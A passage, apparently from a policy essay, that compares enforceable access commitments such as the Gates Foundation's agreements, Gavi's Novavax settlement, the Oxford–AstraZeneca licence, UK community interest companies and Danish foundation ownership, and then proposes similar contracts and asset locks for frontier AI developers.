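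The farmer in Malawi can't enforce the agreement, because it expressly denies rights to outsiders. But the Gates Foundation has its own reasons to enforce it, because it made the investment under tax rules that require a charitable purpose and could face penalties if it let the company misuse the money. The foundation and the company can change the terms only by written agreement between them.

The duty is still narrow. It excludes cancer, Immunocore's main business, and the company does not have to bring a drug to market unless the two sides agree on funding. The company can also charge an affordable price, so the farmer would probably still need a health ministry or a charity to buy the drug for her.

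### What happens when a company breaks its word

The Gates Foundation sued the Canadian vaccine maker PnuVax in 2019 over a grant of about $30 million for a pneumonia vaccine that would cost a dollar a dose. According to Global News' *Gates Foundation sues Canadian company over ‘misuse’ of $30M grant* (2019), the foundation alleged that PnuVax had moved $3 million into an account it used to pay overdue rent. The foundation had ended the grant after an audit and wanted the unspent money back, while PnuVax demanded another $11 million. The foundation dropped the case in May 2019, and neither side had to pay costs.

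That lawsuit shows that the foundation is willing to go to court, but it was about how PnuVax spent the money, not access to a finished vaccine. No court is known to have ordered a company to supply a product cheaply under one of these agreements. The foundation often has leverage without going to court. It once used technical breaches of an investment agreement to make the lender Root Capital improve its internal controls, according to ImpactAlpha's *Linchpin of Gates Foundation’s health strategies, ‘global access agreements’ fail*. The German vaccine developer CureVac (2023) warned investors about the foundation's right to withdraw its investment, so at least one company treats that right as a financial risk.

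An ordinary purchase contract provides a better example of a costly remedy. Gavi, an alliance that buys vaccines for poorer countries, paid Novavax in advance for COVID-19 vaccine under a 2021 agreement. Novavax ended the deal in late 2022, saying that Gavi had not bought the 350 million doses it had promised and that the payments were non-refundable. Gavi accused Novavax of breaking the contract, according to BioPharma Dive, and the dispute went to arbitration.

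Gavi and Novavax settled in February 2024. Novavax paid $75 million at once and agreed to pay up to $400 million more by the end of 2028 (Gavi, 2024). Supplying vaccines to poorer countries reduces what Novavax owes, and Gavi can claim up to $225 million of additional vaccines if there is demand. The total could reach $700 million, the amount Gavi had paid in advance. Unlike damages in a shareholder lawsuit, this money goes to an organisation whose job is to vaccinate people in poor countries.

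Access agreements can also fail to cover the product people later need. Before the pandemic, the Gates Foundation invested in CureVac and BioNTech and gave grants to Moderna, which all later developed COVID-19 vaccines. But a foundation spokesman told ImpactAlpha that those agreements did not list COVID-19 among the diseases they covered. CEPI, a coalition that funds vaccine research, gave Moderna money in January 2020 without any access condition. Its chief executive, Richard Hatchett, said he would do the same again because speed was critical. By June 2021, only 0.3% of the doses given worldwide had gone to low-income countries.

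Immunocore's agreement has the same gap, because the foundation can ask to add a new disease but the company has to consent. This problem would be harder to solve in a contract with an AI developer, since the product that will be most useful in five years may not exist yet.

### The Oxford–AstraZeneca vaccine

Scientists at Oxford University had developed a leading COVID-19 vaccine candidate by early 2020 and planned to offer it to manufacturers free of royalties, according to *AstraZeneca’s covid-19 (mis)adventure and the future of vaccine equity*. Oxford instead gave an exclusive licence to the drug company AstraZeneca, which promised in return to sell the vaccine without profit during the pandemic, and permanently in low- and middle-income countries.

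AstraZeneca licensed production to the Serum Institute of India, which agreed to supply a billion doses to those countries, including 400 million by the end of 2020 (University of Oxford, *Oxford University's COVID-19 vaccine*). The Institute missed that deadline because regulators had barely begun to approve the vaccine. In March 2021 the Indian government halted vaccine exports as cases surged at home, a decision that no contract between Oxford and AstraZeneca could have prevented.

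Even so, this arrangement has reached far more people than any AI developer's pledge has. By AstraZeneca's count, the company and its partners had supplied about two billion doses by November 2021, roughly two thirds of them to low- and lower-middle-income countries. The Serum Institute charged $3 to $5 a dose, while Pfizer and Moderna were reportedly charging wealthy countries $20 to $40. The vaccine saved more lives in its first year than any other COVID-19 vaccine.

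The promise weakened when AstraZeneca decided in late 2021 to start making a profit. The company said developing countries would still pay no more than cost. Oxfam replied that 75 middle-income countries, including Indonesia and the Philippines, would lose the non-profit price, and accused AstraZeneca of breaking its word.

Outsiders could not check who was right, because Oxford and AstraZeneca had refused repeated requests to publish the licence. MSF (2022), the medical charity also known as Doctors Without Borders, complained that AstraZeneca had not disclosed its costs or how it defined its terms. Oxford, as the licensor, was presumably the party that could enforce the promise, but it would have had to sue its own commercial partner to do so. The governments of those 75 countries could not read the terms they were relying on.

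### The British asset lock

A community interest company (CIC) is a UK legal form for businesses that serve a community. It can sell things and pay its staff like any other company, but an "asset lock" restricts where its property can go. According to the CIC Regulator's *Asset locked body mystery revealed* (2019), a CIC may transfer assets only if it receives full market value, the recipient is a charity or another asset-locked body, or the transfer benefits the community. The regulator must consent if the company's articles don't name the recipient.

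A community interest company (CIC) can have shareholders, but it can pay them no more than 35% of its distributable profits as dividends. Another cap once limited the dividend on each share to 20% of what the investor had paid for it. After complaints that the rules deterred investors, the regulator recommended dropping the per-share cap and keeping the overall one, according to Muckle LLP's *CIC Regulator favours reform of dividend and interest caps* (2014).

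Unlike the shareholders of a public benefit corporation, the members of a CIC can't vote to turn it into an ordinary company. It can become a charity or close down. If it closes, shareholders get back no more than they paid in, and any surplus goes to another asset-locked body.

Anyone who thinks a CIC is misusing its assets can complain to a public regulator, which can investigate and, in serious cases, remove directors or sue in the company's name. The farmer could write to this regulator but, as with an attorney general, she couldn't make it act. In *We need pumped up CICs regulation, not a watered-down watchdog*, Preston notes that other authorities, not the CIC regulator, punished some of the companies that broke the rules in recent years. He also criticises the government's interest in merging the regulator into Companies House, which keeps the UK's register of companies.

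The lock also doesn't require a CIC to deliver anything in particular. It protects the CIC's money well, but someone still has to specify who the money is for. A CIC that ran an AI model could charge every user the full price and spend its profits on a community in Surrey.

### Danish foundations that own companies

In Denmark, nonprofit foundations control a quarter of the 100 largest companies, according to Hansmann and Thomsen (2018). The best known is the Novo Nordisk Foundation, which controls the drug maker Novo Nordisk. It owns a little over a quarter of the company's shares but has roughly three quarters of the votes. The OpenAI Foundation owned about the same proportion of OpenAI in 2025.

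No shareholder can replace the directors of a Danish foundation. They choose their own successors, and their pay doesn't depend on the company's profits. The Danish Business Authority, a state agency, supervises the foundation and can dismiss unfit directors. The board also needs official approval to change the foundation's purpose. On this point Danish law is stricter than OpenAI's agreement with California, which gives the attorney general notice of such a change but no veto.

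There is little evidence that companies fail without a profit-seeking owner. Foundation-owned companies are about as profitable as others, though they grow more slowly and take fewer risks. Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues found in *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* that Danish foundation-owned companies change managers less often, borrow less and plan further ahead. *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (2023), a review of research from several European countries and the United States, concludes that the model is financially sustainable and socially responsive, but only with good governance.

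These studies can't fully separate the effect of foundation ownership from the effect of the founders who chose it. A founder who gives a company to a foundation probably already ran it cautiously, and is more likely to give it away if it is already successful.

Hansmann and Thomsen also found that companies tended to do better when their foundation's board kept some distance from the company's managers, so that it could judge them as an outside owner would. The OpenAI Foundation's board has much less of this distance because it overlaps heavily with the company's board.

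None of this obliges a foundation's company to serve people who can't pay. Novo Nordisk's profits have paid for much research at Danish universities and hospitals, which may benefit patients everywhere in the long run. But in 2024 the company let its contract to supply insulin pens to South Africa's public health service lapse, while it was struggling to make enough of its other drugs to meet demand. Foundation ownership affects where the profits go and how patient the owner is, but it doesn't determine the company's prices or which countries it supplies.

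### DeepMind's attempt to leave Google's control

The AI laboratory DeepMind (now Google DeepMind) spent years trying to change its legal structure after Google bought it in 2014 for more than $500 million. According to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021), DeepMind's leaders proposed separating part of the business from Google or adopting a legal form that nonprofits use. They argued that a single company shouldn't control AI as powerful as what they were trying to build.

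Google ended the talks in April 2021. According to a press report quoted in *DeepMind and Google Brain are merging*, it told DeepMind that the nonprofit structure didn't make sense after all the money Google had put in. DeepMind was still losing money and depended on Google to pay for researchers and computing power. DeepMind's work would go to an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives. Two years later, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain.

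DeepMind's founders asked for independence after they had given up their bargaining power by selling the company to Google. As far as is publicly known, nothing in the sale entitled DeepMind to a different structure. An enforceable promise of independence would have required a contract before the sale, with a remedy such as a right to buy the laboratory back. Even that contract would have changed who controlled the technology without obliging anyone to offer it to people who cannot pay.

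### What makes a duty work

| Design | Duty to people who aren't customers | Who can enforce it | Remedy | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immunocore's agreement | Efforts to supply HIV and tuberculosis drugs affordably in 73 countries | The Gates Foundation | Court order, share buy-back, licence to make the drugs | Both parties together |
| Gavi's contract with Novavax | Supply of vaccines for poorer countries | Gavi | Up to $700 million in cash and vaccines, under the settlement | Both parties together |
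| Oxford's licence to AstraZeneca | No profit on vaccines in poorer countries | Probably Oxford | Unpublished | Probably both parties together |
| Community interest company | Use of its assets for a community | The regulator | Investigation, removal of directors, lawsuits | Nobody can remove the asset lock while the company remains a CIC |
| Danish foundation | Whatever its own charter requires | The Danish Business Authority | Dismissal of directors | The foundation's board, with official approval |

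The two contracts that funders could enforce most effectively, Immunocore's and Novavax's, concern something an outsider can check, such as a drug for a listed disease or a number of doses. They give the right to sue to an organisation that would lose money or fail at its own job if the company didn't deliver. Breaking them also has consequences for the company beyond embarrassment. AstraZeneca's promise was nearly as specific, but the party that could enforce it was much less motivated to do so. CICs and Danish foundations are better at keeping wealth from investors, because changing them requires an outsider's consent, but their directors decide whom to serve.

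The Gates Foundation has already used this kind of contract with a company that applies AI. According to Law Insider's *Global Access Commitments Agreement*, the foundation invested $35 million in 2021 in Exscientia, a British firm that uses AI to design drugs, in return for access commitments. Recursion, an American company that later bought Exscientia, refiled the agreement with its own documents in 2025, which suggests that the commitments survived the takeover. Exscientia was not a frontier developer, and its promises concern medicines, not access to an AI model, but its use of AI evidently did not prevent it from making enforceable promises to people in poor countries.

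### An access contract for an AI model

A frontier developer could sign a similar contract with Malawi's health ministry. The developer would promise to run a free Chichewa voice service that works on a basic phone, is available 99% of the time and passes an agreed test of medical accuracy. In return, the ministry would help translate and test the service. The ministry would have its own reason to complain if the service failed, because its clinics would be relying on it.

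Suppose this service, like the assistant that OpenAI might offer in Malawi, costs $20 million a year to run and brings in $2 million. A ten-year contract would cost the developer $180 million, about a quarter of 1% of the value of Anthropic's public benefit fund at the offer price. The contract could require the developer to pay the ministry $5 million for each quarter the service was down, roughly what another company would charge to replace it. A much larger payment would give the developer a stronger reason to keep the service running, but American courts often refuse to enforce a fixed sum that looks like a punishment rather than an estimate of the loss.

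Immunocore's harshest remedy, the licence, would be more dangerous for an AI developer than for a drug company. A drug company can use its patents to stop someone who makes a cheap drug for Malawi from selling it in Germany. But an AI model is a set of files, and if a local operator leaked them, anyone in the world could use them, perhaps with the safeguards removed. Investors would fear losing the company's most valuable asset, and safety researchers would also have good reason to object. It would be safer to make the developer pay a competitor to provide the service on the competitor's own computers.

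The developer would also need a right to suspend the service if it proved dangerous, but the developer might use that right as an excuse to save money. Immunocore's agreement handles this sensibly. The company can hold back an early drug on safety grounds, but it has to consult the Gates Foundation, explain its decision in writing and say what evidence would change its mind.

The main obstacle is bargaining power. Immunocore accepted demanding terms for up to $40 million, which is about 0.05% of the $81.3 billion Anthropic raised in its public offering. A charity is unlikely to buy many concessions from a company that can raise that much from investors who ask for none. Governments have more to offer, since developers want their contracts, data, electricity and permits. A group of poorer countries could also pay in advance for access, as Gavi did for vaccines, and demand the money back if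 the developer didn't deliver. The public would then be paying for access rather than receiving it as a gift from the developer.

Founders might have a better reason than money to refuse, because a ten-year promise of a voice service could look foolish in three years if cheap phones come with a good model built in. Hatchett's argument about speed applies to AI as well. A contract can allow for this by letting the two sides agree to replace the service with something of equal value. But the developer would need the ministry's consent, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has accepted such a limit on its discretion in its promises to humanity.

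### Locks and separate boards

A developer could copy the asset lock by limiting dividends in its certificate of incorporation and giving an outside charity a special share with a veto over changes. If investors value a company only for the profits it can pay them, limiting dividends to 35% of profits would reduce the value of its shares by about 65%. Anthropic's offering would then have raised about $28 billion instead of $81.3 billion. The estimate is rough, but it explains why no listed developer is likely to try this and why OpenAI gave up its profit cap when it needed more money.

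Locking only the money a company has already promised to give away would cost far less. Anthropic, for example, could write an asset lock into the rules of its public benefit fund, so that the company couldn't take the shares back, and give an outside body the power to enforce it. This would cost shareholders nothing beyond what Anthropic has already announced. The fund could also keep the flexibility Anthropic wanted from an LLC, since a rule like the British one would still let it pay workers who lose their jobs to AI, as long as the payments benefit the community. The founders could no longer change their minds, which may be why they have not offered such a lock.

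OpenAI could follow the Danish model by giving its Foundation a mostly separate board and the attorney general a veto over changes to its mission. The company would lose some of the speed and shared knowledge that it says overlapping boards provide. To help people who can't pay, the Foundation would also have to set a spending target. If it spent 5% of its $140 billion each year and reserved 30% of that spending for low-income countries, they would receive about $2.1 billion annually. Investors would have little reason to object, because the money already belongs to a charity. The Foundation's directors might object because they would lose some freedom to choose causes.

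The OpenAI Foundation is also better placed than any outside donor to demand an access contract, because it appoints the directors of OpenAI Group PBC and is entitled to use the company's models for free. It could sign a contract with the company that health ministries have the right to enforce. DeepMind's experience suggests doing this before OpenAI sells shares to the public, while there are fewer investors to object and the company can still disclose the obligation in its prospectus.
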